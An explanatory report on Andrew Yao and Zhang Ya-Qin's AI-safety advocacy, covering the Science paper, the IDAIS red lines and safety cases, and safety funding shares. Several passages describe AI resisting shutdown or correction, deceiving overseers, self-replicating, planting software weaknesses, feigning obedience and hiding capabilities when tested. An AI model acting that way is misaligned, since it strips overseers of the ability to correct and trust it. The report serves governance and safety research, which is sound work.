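# Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Tsinghua scientists' advocacy on AI risk

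## Who Yao and Zhang are and why they think AI is dangerous

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are senior computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control. In 2023 they started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists, with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao, a theorist, is concerned that AI lacks the proofs that computer scientists expect of an algorithm. Zhang spent much of his career building products, and he worries about what happens as AI moves off the screen and into machines, infrastructure and the human body.

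### Careers and posts

Yao was born in Shanghai in 1946, grew up in Taiwan and went to Harvard in 1967 to study physics. His wife, the computer scientist Frances Yao, introduced him to algorithms, according to the South China Morning Post's profile *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. He taught in the United States for nearly three decades, mostly at Stanford and Princeton. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on the theory of computation, which includes some of the founding ideas of modern cryptography.

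Yao moved to Tsinghua in 2004 and set up an undergraduate programme there, the "Yao Class", whose graduates founded companies such as the driverless-car firm Pony.ai. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and of its College of AI, which opened in April 2024, and he heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. TIME (2024) reported that he had established four AI institutes across China since 2018 and that President Xi Jinping had praised his teaching and research.

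Zhang became known for his work on digital video. International standards include several of his methods for compressing and transmitting images, and in 1997, at 31, he became the youngest-ever Fellow of the engineers' association IEEE, according to NetEase's biography *重要嘉宾:清华大学张亚勤院士*. He worked at Microsoft and then became president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he started the driverless-car programme Apollo.

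Around 2020 Zhang founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). In a November 2025 speech, *未来,每个人、每个设备都将拥有智能体* ("In future, every person and every device will have an agent"), he said it had more than 20 professors and 400 doctoral students, postdocs and researchers. They had worked with ByteDance on reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek on reward models and with Alibaba on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Zhang's institute is therefore helping to advance the technology he warns about, which gives him first-hand knowledge of it and a stake in its success.

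Both men warn mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what its designers and users intend. A badly aligned system need not be catastrophic, because people who notice the fault can retrain it or switch it off. Loss of control means they can no longer do so. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. Loss of control and misuse by people are two ways this could happen.

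### Yao's case: no theoretical guarantees

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao told the reporter Jin Yezi that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task, was arriving faster than expected. He said safety would matter all the more because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. In the same interview, published as *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), Yao also mentioned that AI might become smarter than people and hard to control, a prediction he credited to "several experts". He made the point about guarantees in his own name, and it is the one his career equips him to make.

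A problem that Yao published in 1982 gives a good idea of what such a guarantee looks like. Two millionaires, Alice and Bob, want to find out which of them is richer, but neither will tell the other, or any third person, how much they own. Say that Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice also has an encryption function *E* that anyone can compute and only she can undo. They proceed like this:

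1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, computes *k* = *E*(*x*), and sends Alice the number *m* = *k* − *j* + 1.
2. Alice decrypts ten numbers in a row: *m*, *m* + 1, and so on up to *m* + 9. The *j*-th of these is *k*, so its decryption is Bob's *x*. The other nine decryptions look like noise, and Alice cannot tell which of the ten is his.
3. Alice picks a random prime *p* and takes the remainder of each decrypted number on division by *p*, trying another prime if any two remainders fall too close together. She leaves the first *i* remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the rest, and sends Bob all ten along with *p*.
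4. Bob looks only at the *j*-th number. If it equals the remainder of his own *x*, Alice left it alone, so *j* is no larger than *i* and she is at least as rich as he is. If it is off by one, he is richer. He tells her the result.

For instance, if Alice has 5 and Bob has 8, Alice adds 1 to the sixth number and every number after it. Bob sees that the eighth number is off by one, so he knows he has more.

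The guarantee has two halves. Bob's first message is a random number whatever his fortune, so apart from the final result Alice learns nothing from it, however fast her computer. Bob holds nine other numbers from Alice, but without her key he cannot tell which of them she changed. This second half depends on an assumption that nobody has proved, namely that Bob has no practical way to undo *E* or to learn anything useful about the decrypted values. Both halves also assume that the two follow the steps, although each may study every message for clues. Cryptographers call such an opponent "semi-honest". (Yao's 1982 argument was less formal than a modern proof; others later supplied rigorous ones for his general method of computing on private data.)

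Within those limits, the claim covers every pair of fortunes and every practical method of snooping, including methods nobody has thought of yet. If it fails, either someone broke *E* or someone departed from the steps. The claim does not cover false inputs, because nothing in the protocol stops Alice from lying about her wealth at the start.

Nobody writes the method that a trained neural network follows. Its developers choose an architecture and a score to maximise, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well on the training examples. Since there are no written steps to reason about, developers test the network instead, and a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Researchers can prove, for certain networks, that a slight change to an image will not alter the label the network gives it, and learning theory can bound the average error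 on new data that resemble the training data. But these results are far from a proof that a system will never deceive its users, or that it will accept being switched off.

The lack of a proof does not by itself make something dangerous, since doctors prescribe drugs after trials, without a proof that they are safe. Yao's point supports alarm only if these systems are also becoming powerful enough for an untested case to be ruinous, and he has made that argument on other occasions. At the same conference a year earlier, he said that AI amplifies the internet's existing risks and had made data security 100 times harder to manage, as Sun (2024) reported in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*. The figure is best not taken literally. He said computing power is more frightening because it solves problems that were once out of reach, and he cited Alan Turing for the idea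 that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough of it. According to TIME, he has also warned that future systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Others quote him, without giving a date or occasion, as saying that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough.

### Whether anyone can supply the guarantee

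The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose supplying the missing proof. In *Provably safe systems*, they call for AGI that provably meets requirements written by people, and argue that no other path guarantees control. Tegmark (2023) argued in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* that guardrails only try to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent opponent. He wants the harm to be impossible under the laws of physics.

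Russell, who founded IDAIS with Yao and Zhang, has a related programme he calls "provably beneficial AI", which uses mathematical guarantees to limit what a system can do (Cheng, 2025, *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*). In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell compared the current practice of building a system first and making it safe afterwards to being handed an alien spaceship and told to make its contents harmless. He prefers systems that are safe by construction.

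The obvious difficulty is defining the requirement. "The system does no harm" lacks the exact mathematical meaning that "Bob learns only who is richer" has in the millionaires' problem, where the secret is a number. A list of forbidden outcomes omits whatever its writers failed to foresee, and a rule such as "do what people would want" leaves "want" undefined. A proof can be valid even if the requirement it is built on is faulty, just as Yao's protocol correctly compares the numbers it is given even if a millionaire lies about his wealth.

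Tegmark and Omohundro reply, in a passage that Downes quotes in a blog post on their paper, that before anyone tries to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct", people can work on the many unsolved problems with clear specifications, such as secure software, private data and protected infrastructure. Tegmark (2025), in a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, went further and suggested not deploying the most powerful networks at all, but using them to write ordinary programs. A person states what the program must do, the AI writes both the code and a proof that the code does it, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python confirms the proof. In his group's tests, AI systems completed the whole task in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He expected these rates to rise quickly.

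This is a good answer for a messaging app or a power station's control software, where someone can define correct behaviour in advance. It is weaker for the products that companies actually sell, and the objection still applies to them, because they are the networks themselves, talking to people and acting for them in situations nobody listed in advance.

In public talks on AI safety in 2024, Yao presented both Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe AGI and Russell's beneficial AGI as promising routes to safe AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and hold that their approach is the only path. In the 2025 interview, Yao moved directly from the lack of guarantees to the need for safety governance, and did not ask for provably safe AI. The declaration that he and Zhang signed at the London IDAIS meeting in April 2026 supports using proofs to protect software that AI might attack, which is a more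 modest aim than proving an AI system itself safe. In the text that Tsinghua University published as *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories name formal verification, the technique of proving software correct, as one of several ways to strengthen critical digital infrastructure, and write that no single technical approach is enough for that job.

### Zhang's case: from information to machines and bodies

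Zhang focuses on what AI systems are connected to. At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, he said the risk of AI models was still manageable but would rise rapidly once "information intelligence" extended to physical and biological intelligence, Yicai reported. The first of his three layers of risk is in software, where models produce errors and false information. The second appears when the same models run robots and drones or link with the human brain, and the third when economic, financial and military systems come to depend on them.

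He gave a darker version in a Chinese text that Tsinghua University published the same year. That version puts the financial and military uses in the second kind of risk, along with loss of control and deliberate abuse. The third kind is existential, in that large models might bring dangers on the scale of nuclear weapons or pandemics. He added that AI research was still early enough for people to change its direction.

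Zhang's argument rests mostly on AI's move from providing information to taking action. A person can usually read a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but a mistake by a robot or a brain implant takes effect in the physical world as it happens. Zhang therefore thinks government cannot wait. In the 2024 text he rejects the view, which he says is common among technologists, that they should finish building the models before regulators step in, because by then it may be too late. He would regulate frontier models and leave ordinary ones mostly alone, and he wants a person or company to be responsible for the mistakes of every robot and agent. He also wants frontier developers to spend a tenth of their investment on risk research. In March 2024 he said that scientists and entrepreneurs must "simultaneously develop and govern". A year earlier he had gone further and asked nations to put safety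 and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances, according to CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else*.

Zhang's own favourite example of physical AI suggests that risk does not always rise in the order he gives. In the November 2025 speech, he said that the driverless fleet he started at Baidu had covered 200 million kilometres without a casualty or major accident, and was 17 times safer than human drivers. He is not a neutral judge of that fleet, but even a much smaller advantage would show that giving AI a body can reduce harm when the task is narrow and engineers have spent years on it.

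The order also fails at the other end, because purely digital AI can already do physical damage. The London signatories, including Zhang, expected people with minimal skills to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They had in mind attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies and electricity grids, which require no robot. How much a system can reach and how freely it acts seem to matter more than whether it is digital or physical, and Zhang's later statements have moved toward this view.

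Zhang's forecasts make the matter urgent. In the 2024 text he thought AGI might take ten or even twenty years. In March 2025 he spoke to the newspaper Global Times at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. In Chen's interview, *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, he defined AGI as AI that surpasses more than 95% of people at more than 95% of tasks. He expected it in three stages: about five years for digital AI, ten for humanoid robots and other physical AI, and fifteen to twenty for biological AI such as brain-computer interfaces. By November 2025 he gave "probably less than five years" for the digital stage and kept his estimates for humanoids and biological AI. On this schedule, the digital stage, which he considers the easiest to manage, ends around 2030.

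In the Boao interview, Zhang combined warnings with optimism. He said that people should start taking AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons now. But when Chen asked him for the greatest risk in AI development, he chose "AI isolation", the splitting of the world into separate AI systems for geopolitical reasons, rather than any of the dangers described so far. He said that all the technical risks can be overcome. These statements are compatible if he believes that scientists can solve the technical problems only by working together. Even so, he is more optimistic than those who doubt that anyone can control a superhuman system.

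Later in 2025 Zhang's emphasis shifted to the models themselves. In a signed editorial for a Chinese science journal, *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seizing the great opportunity of AI"), he wrote that the risk of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm had risen from low to medium. He added that models were increasingly deceiving people, escaping their constraints and resisting human oversight, most noticeably when a new version came out. He expected the spread of agents to multiply the danger, because their behaviour is hard to predict and one failure can set off others. He also wrote that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every seven months while international governance was getting weaker. The two-page editorial cites no tests for these claims, so it is better evidence of what Zhang believes than of how models behave. In 2024 he had called the risks of purely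 digital AI manageable, but those risks include deception and resistance to oversight.

His public remarks have continued to focus on agents. At Boao in March 2026 he called this the first year of AI agents and repeated that each must have a clearly responsible party, according to GMT8 Press' *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026). That June he sorted AI risk into technical malfunction, misuse and social upheaval caused by new technology, this time without a separate category for existential risk. As an example of malfunction, he described groups of agents or robots gaining access to financial networks, nuclear power stations or electricity grids and then failing, as Ge (2026) reported in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*.

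### A third view at Tsinghua

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978 and is dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, explains the danger differently from Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. He divides the history of AI into three generations, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. The first used hand-written rules and was rigid. The second learns from data, and its systems are fragile, opaque and hard to control. A third generation would have to combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power to fix these problems.

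Zhang Ya-Qin expects the serious danger to come as AI spreads into new domains, and Yao speaks of machines that may one day outgrow their makers. Zhang Bo, by contrast, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that nobody can reliably steer a neural network. This is a weaker loss of control than the one Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin fear, because people could still switch the network off. At that time he worried about fraud with faked voices and faces, and dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons.

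Like Yao, he blames the way AI is built, but he is less hopeful that the problem can be fully solved. He argues that machines cannot become intelligent while obeying people completely, and that they need some freedom and initiative. If he is right, even a better theory would leave intelligent machines partly outside human control. He therefore recommends practical measures: rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, remedies prepared in advance for accidents, and legal penalties for deliberate misuse. Logogram also points out that he is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, and so has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

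## The Science paper and the calls for safety research money

The evaluation and supervision that Zhang Bo recommends cost money, and so would any attempt to provide the guarantees that Yao finds missing. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have both signed demands for this funding, and they make the fullest argument for it in a paper they wrote with 22 others.

### From open letter to journal article

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) was released as an open letter on 24 October 2023, Verdict reported, about a week before the first intergovernmental AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Three of its 24 authors work at Tsinghua: Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, who heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Russell, another co-author, told TIME that governments had accepted the risks were real and were asking the AI community what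 to do, and that the statement was an answer.

The journal Science published a later version, with 25 authors, on 20 May 2024, just before the second summit, under the title *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). The October version listed five research problems. In a revised preprint, Bengio and colleagues added a sixth, on reducing bias and including the values of the many populations AI will affect. They also replaced a power to "pause" development with a power to halt both development and deployment. For Science, they split the research problems into two lists, added an estimate of how little AI research concerns safety, and asked developers for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Regulators already ask for them in aviation and for some medical devices. The demand for a third of research budgets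 appeared in every version.

The author list does not show who wrote which part, so Yao or Zhang may have drafted the funding demand or merely agreed to it. The preprint marks only Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, the last two names on the list, as equal contributors. Russell told TIME that the group wanted to be "reasonably free of influence from vested interests", although one co-author is chief technology officer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Academics who ask for research money also have an interest, since their field would receive much of it.

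### The argument of the paper

The paper begins with the speed of progress. In 2019 GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could not reliably count to ten, and four years later such systems wrote software. Bengio and colleagues argued that companies could afford to go much further. Alphabet, Google's parent, held $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2022, while GPT-4 had cost somewhat over $100 million to make. AI was also helping to write code and design chips for future AI systems. They saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, because software can work faster than people and run in millions of copies. They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains within the current decade or the next. The cash figures show that companies could pay for larger models, but they are not evidence that those models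 would outperform people.

The danger comes from AI agents. A malicious developer could give an agent a harmful goal, or a careful developer could do so by accident, because nobody knows how to align AI reliably with complex values. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist correction, since it cannot reach the goal once people switch it off. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" suggests that such a system might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or plant weaknesses in the software it writes and exploit them later.

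In 2023 this part of the argument rested mostly on theory and early experiments, but the evidence has since grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda that Yao and Zhang helped to steer, describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It treats this behaviour as an early warning of loss of control, which is a weaker claim than saying that systems are already beyond correction.

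Competition could also lead people to hand control to AI, even if no AI tries to take it. If AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, a company or army that insists on human checks may fall behind one that drops them, and AI could end up in roles that nobody can easily remove it from. This assumes that dropping the checks gives an advantage, which is doubtful where mistakes are expensive and quickly noticed.

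Competition also helps to explain why safety research lags. A company that neglects safety keeps the gains while society bears much of the harm, and the authors compare this to manufacturers releasing waste into rivers. In the Science version, they estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Because that figure counts papers and misses unpublished company research, it is better evidence of academic neglect than of what developers spend.

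The authors' first list of research problems covers what developers need in order to build safe systems:

- overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output;
- making them behave predictably in new situations;
- understanding their inner workings;
- including the values of the people they affect;
- preparing for failures so far seen mainly in theory, such as a model that feigns obedience.

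The other list, for regulators and society at large, consists of tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment, better risk assessment, and defences for when prevention fails.

The paper says governments should require developers to register frontier systems, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and should be able to inspect models before release. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development or stop it. Until such laws exist, companies should commit in advance to the specific safety measures they will take if a model turns out to have particular dangerous abilities. Small and predictable models should face few hurdles, which is also Zhang's position. Russell stressed in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that the group wanted strict government regulation, not voluntary codes written by industry.

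### A third, a tenth, or no number

Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Yao, Zhang and the other signatories of the first IDAIS statement asked leading developers for the same minimum that month. They also wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). In their own remarks for that release, neither of which gave a figure, Zhang called it crucial to "invest heavily" in safety research and Yao spoke of working together as a global community. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the Beijing meeting in March, repeated the one-third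 figure.

On 24 March, thirteen days after that statement, Zhang asked AI developers to spend a tenth of their funds on risk research, Yicai reported from the China Development Forum. In the organisers' record of the panel, he asks for more spending on risk research without giving a percentage, and recommends the red lines agreed in Beijing. He therefore promoted the Beijing statement's rules in the same talk in which he asked for less than a third of the budget share its signatories had asked for. In a text from June 2024, 17 days after the Science paper appeared, Zhang again used the lower figure, asking companies, national foundations and research institutes to devote "10%+" of their investment in large models to risk research. He gives no reason for the figure.

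The two figures are compatible, because both are minimums and may apply to different totals. But a tenth is easier to ask of companies, and a research centre of China's State Council hosted the forum where Zhang proposed it. His statements don't make clear whether he thought a third was unrealistic for that audience or never regarded it as his own figure.

Later calls for funding are less specific about the amount. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the September meeting in Venice, proposed global funds for research on safety and on ways to check developers' claims, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI R&D spending. These funds would pay for independent research, whereas a company could spend its third in its own laboratories. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*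 (2026) summarises the declaration without giving a budget share.

### What each rule would yield

If a company invested $10 billion in large models in a year, with $6 billion going to R&D and $4 billion to serving customers, the one-third rule would require it to spend $2 billion on safety. The other $4 billion of R&D would go to capabilities, twice the amount for safety, although Bengio and colleagues describe the two amounts as "comparable". Zhang's 10% rule would require $1 billion if it covers all investment, as his June wording suggests, or $600 million if it covers only R&D. If it covers all investment, it would require more than the one-third rule for any company that spent less than 30% of its investment on R&D. The phrase "a significant fraction" does not specify an amount.

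The result depends even more on what counts as safety. Bengio and colleagues include ethical use, and Zhang counts policy research as well as technical work on explainable models. Imagine that the company reports these four projects as its $2 billion of safety spending:

| Project | Cost | Running total as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Studying models' inner workings and testing for dangerous capabilities | $0.2 billion | 3% |
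| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $0.5 billion | 12% |
| Protecting models from theft and monitoring misuse | $0.3 billion | 17% |
| Making coding agents more reliable | $1.0 billion | 33% |

Few people would dispute that the first project counts as safety research. The last one improves a product that the company would want to improve anyway, but it also fits under "robustness", one of the paper's research problems. Depending on how strict they were, an auditor could find that the company spends 3% of its R&D budget on safety or that it already meets the one-third rule, so the company could pass without doing any new work.

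### Whether a fixed share can work

A fixed share grows with the budget, and if it binds every competitor, no company loses ground by paying for safety. But even when the number is clear, the wording matters. Gan (2026) recalls in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superhuman AI. Because the pledge covered only what OpenAI already had, a tenfold increase in its computing power would shrink the pledged amount to 2% of the total.

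Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, notes that outsiders can measure computing power, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to detect capability research relabelled as safety research, and genuine safety work can also make models more capable.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a rule would slow capability progress if everyone agreed on the definition. It assumes that a laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and that the speed of capability progress varies with the square root of the computing power behind it. A one-third rule would raise safety from 5% to about 18% of all computing power. If the increase came out of capability research, progress at any given point would be about 14% slower (the square root of 36.7/50 is 0.86). Zhang's tenth,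 taken from all computing power, would double safety's share and slow progress by about 5%. Applied to R&D alone, it would require 5.5%, barely more than the laboratory's existing 5%.

Gan also finds that early safety work is worth more because it protects everything that follows, but committing to a constant share has little downside in his simulations, provided that safety work does not also advance capabilities. The simulations use assumed risks, so they cannot show that a third is the right share. They suggest that a fixed percentage is a smaller problem than the difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research.

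The 5% starting point is also an assumption, and reliable figures for safety spending in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Gan reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include capability research and internal use, so the figure does not show how much went to safety, but it does suggest that R&D is well above 30% of the total at that laboratory. In that case, a third of R&D would be the more demanding rule.

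A fixed share for safety research makes most sense for public funders, who award grants to named projects that others can inspect. The safety cases in the Science paper are a better test for companies, since a developer would have to show that its system is safe regardless of how much it had spent on safety research. But nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a very capable system, and finding out requires the research that the money would fund.

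### The research agendas since then

Yao and Zhang have since backed two broader efforts to set out what is known and what researchers should do next. They are advisers to the second International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of a separate advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It has a narrower scope than the first report, focusing on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. The experts who led the work had full discretion over its content, so advising on it is weaker evidence of agreement than signing an IDAIS statement.

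Yao and Zhang have a more direct role in the Singapore Consensus, which followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. They and Xue sit on its 14-member steering committee in their individual capacities. Mindermann, who helped lead the 2023 paper, is one of the lead writers. The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

Casper and Mindermann's three priorities include preventing misuse, especially for cyberattacks, sexual abuse material, and biological and chemical weapons. They also include the safety of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so nobody can undo their release. These models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and users can remove their safeguards. The agenda therefore includes filtering dangerous material out of training data and finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models so thoroughly that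 it is hard to train back in.

The remaining priority is handling AI that resists oversight. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision hard for people to check. The paper calls for tests that still work on such models and ways to verify the automated supervisors.

They also made societal resilience a main branch of the agenda, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control. Societal resilience means preparing for failures and misuse that are not prevented, and in the Science paper it had been one item on a list. They hope to guide research funding but do not expect research alone to be enough. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For child sexual abuse material, they consider the science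 comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

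## The five International Dialogues on AI Safety and the rules they propose

The most detailed rules that Yao and Zhang have endorsed come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which met five times between October 2023 and April 2026 and issued a joint statement each time. The signatories first asked governments to register powerful models and shut down dangerous ones, and later added a procedure for deciding which models are safe enough to release. Their warnings also became more urgent, going from a danger in the coming decades in 2023 to one within a year in 2026.

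### How a dialogue works

The four founders convened the first meeting, and the Safe AI Forum now organises the series with local partners. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Forum as a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and it became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

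Each meeting lasts two to four days. Computer scientists and governance experts talk in private and draft a statement, and those who agree with it sign. Afterwards, they often present it to people in power. In Beijing and Shanghai they met Chinese officials and executives, and in Venice policy experts and former heads of state joined for the second half, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes.

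| Meeting | Dates | Hosts and partners | Yao signed | Zhang signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yes | Sources disagree |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Yes |
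| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yes | Yes |

Zhang attended the Venice meeting, as his institute reported in Tsinghua University's *AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) ("AI safety is a 'global public good'"), but it is unclear whether he signed the statement. An English notice, Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), lists him among those who met and says only that "the scientists" signed. FAR.AI's combined list and Futurism both list him as a signatory, but IDAIS's own list for that meeting omits him. The combined list is weaker evidence because it also includes McGurk as an Oxford signatory, and his name is not on the list that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published at the time. It is safer to treat the Venice statement as Yao's commitment and not necessarily Zhang's.

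"Consensus" here means agreement among the signatories, who all came from an invited group. Tsinghua University reported that only some of the 20 or more participants at Ditchley Park signed. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, likens the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped prepare the ground for nuclear treaties. He puts his hope in "disinterested scientists", but the signatories also include people from industry. ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice.

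### Oxford and Beijing: registration and red lines

The Ditchley Park statement came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Its signatories believed AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They expected misuse first, because users could easily get around the safety filters of the time. They also saw a serious risk that later systems would escape human control, and added that even well-aligned AI could weaken existing institutions.

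They wanted governments to require registration by anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derived models. Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Outside auditors would examine each frontier developer's information security and the safety of its models. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are useful because a developer whose predictions keep failing does not understand its own system.

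If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. A company can do this with a model that runs only on its own servers. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can find all the copies, and people who intend to misuse one are unlikely to register it. The signatories also did not specify what the red lines should be.

IDAIS filled that gap in Beijing five months later, with a list that the signatories expected to extend:

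- **Replication and improvement:** No system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have expressly approved this and are helping. Making a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- **Power:** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons:** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
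- **Cyberattacks:** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The rule on power concerns what a system does, while the rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what it is able to do. Regulators can test for an ability before any harm occurs, but banning an ability is strict, because a model that could copy itself breaks the rule even if it never tries. The statement leaves unclear whether "able" describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards, which could determine whether a model complies. The words "unduly" and "substantially" also need definitions that a regulator could apply.

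To enforce the lines, each country would register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, and apply requirements that match a global standard. International auditors would check each country's rules, and its access to global markets would depend on the result. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The United States checks how well other countries supervise their airlines and limits flights by airlines from countries that fall short.

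Developers must show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Tests are available now, but according to Yao, guarantees and proofs for such systems are missing.

### Venice: early warnings and safety cases

Harm may have begun by the time a model crosses a red line, so in Venice IDAIS added early-warning thresholds, which are levels of measured capability that suggest a model is nearing a red line. Models below these thresholds need only limited testing. For models above them, developers must submit a safety case before release, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before further training or deployment.

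The signatories wanted safety cases because testing gives only a rough picture of a model. The official text calls for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. In the version Gardels printed, the developer must transparently show "a low probability of harm". Neither version specifies how low the probability must be. Gardels's version also sets the target for research funds at a third of AI R&D, where the official text has "a significant fraction".

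These thresholds build on the voluntary policies in which companies say what they will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and none of them was from mainland China. By then, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had written their own framework with red lines and early-warning indicators, and the laboratory had tested 18 models against it, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). For biological and chemical risks, the testers could not rule out that most of the models had reached the warning level. A threshold test can therefore be inconclusive, and the Venice procedure has no separate rule for that result.

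The Venice signatories also wanted each country to have an authority that can detect and respond to AI disasters. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on registration, incident reports, emergency plans and "tripwires", events that set off a planned response. The signatories asked for research into how one state could verify another's claims about safety or large training runs. Inspectors could use independent audits, software logs or mechanisms built into AI chips. Arms-control treaties rely on the same idea, that a state will accept limits more readily if it can confirm that its rivals are keeping to them.

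### One model from registration to release

Suppose a company wants to build a powerful model in a country that has adopted the Beijing and Venice rules. IDAIS gives no figures, so the figures in this example are invented.

1. **Registration.** The company expects to use more computing power than the national threshold, so it registers the training run with its government.
2. **Testing.** During training, it tests the model on 100 tasks that a system would need to master in order to copy itself to someone else's computers. The early-warning threshold is 20 tasks, and the model completes 35.
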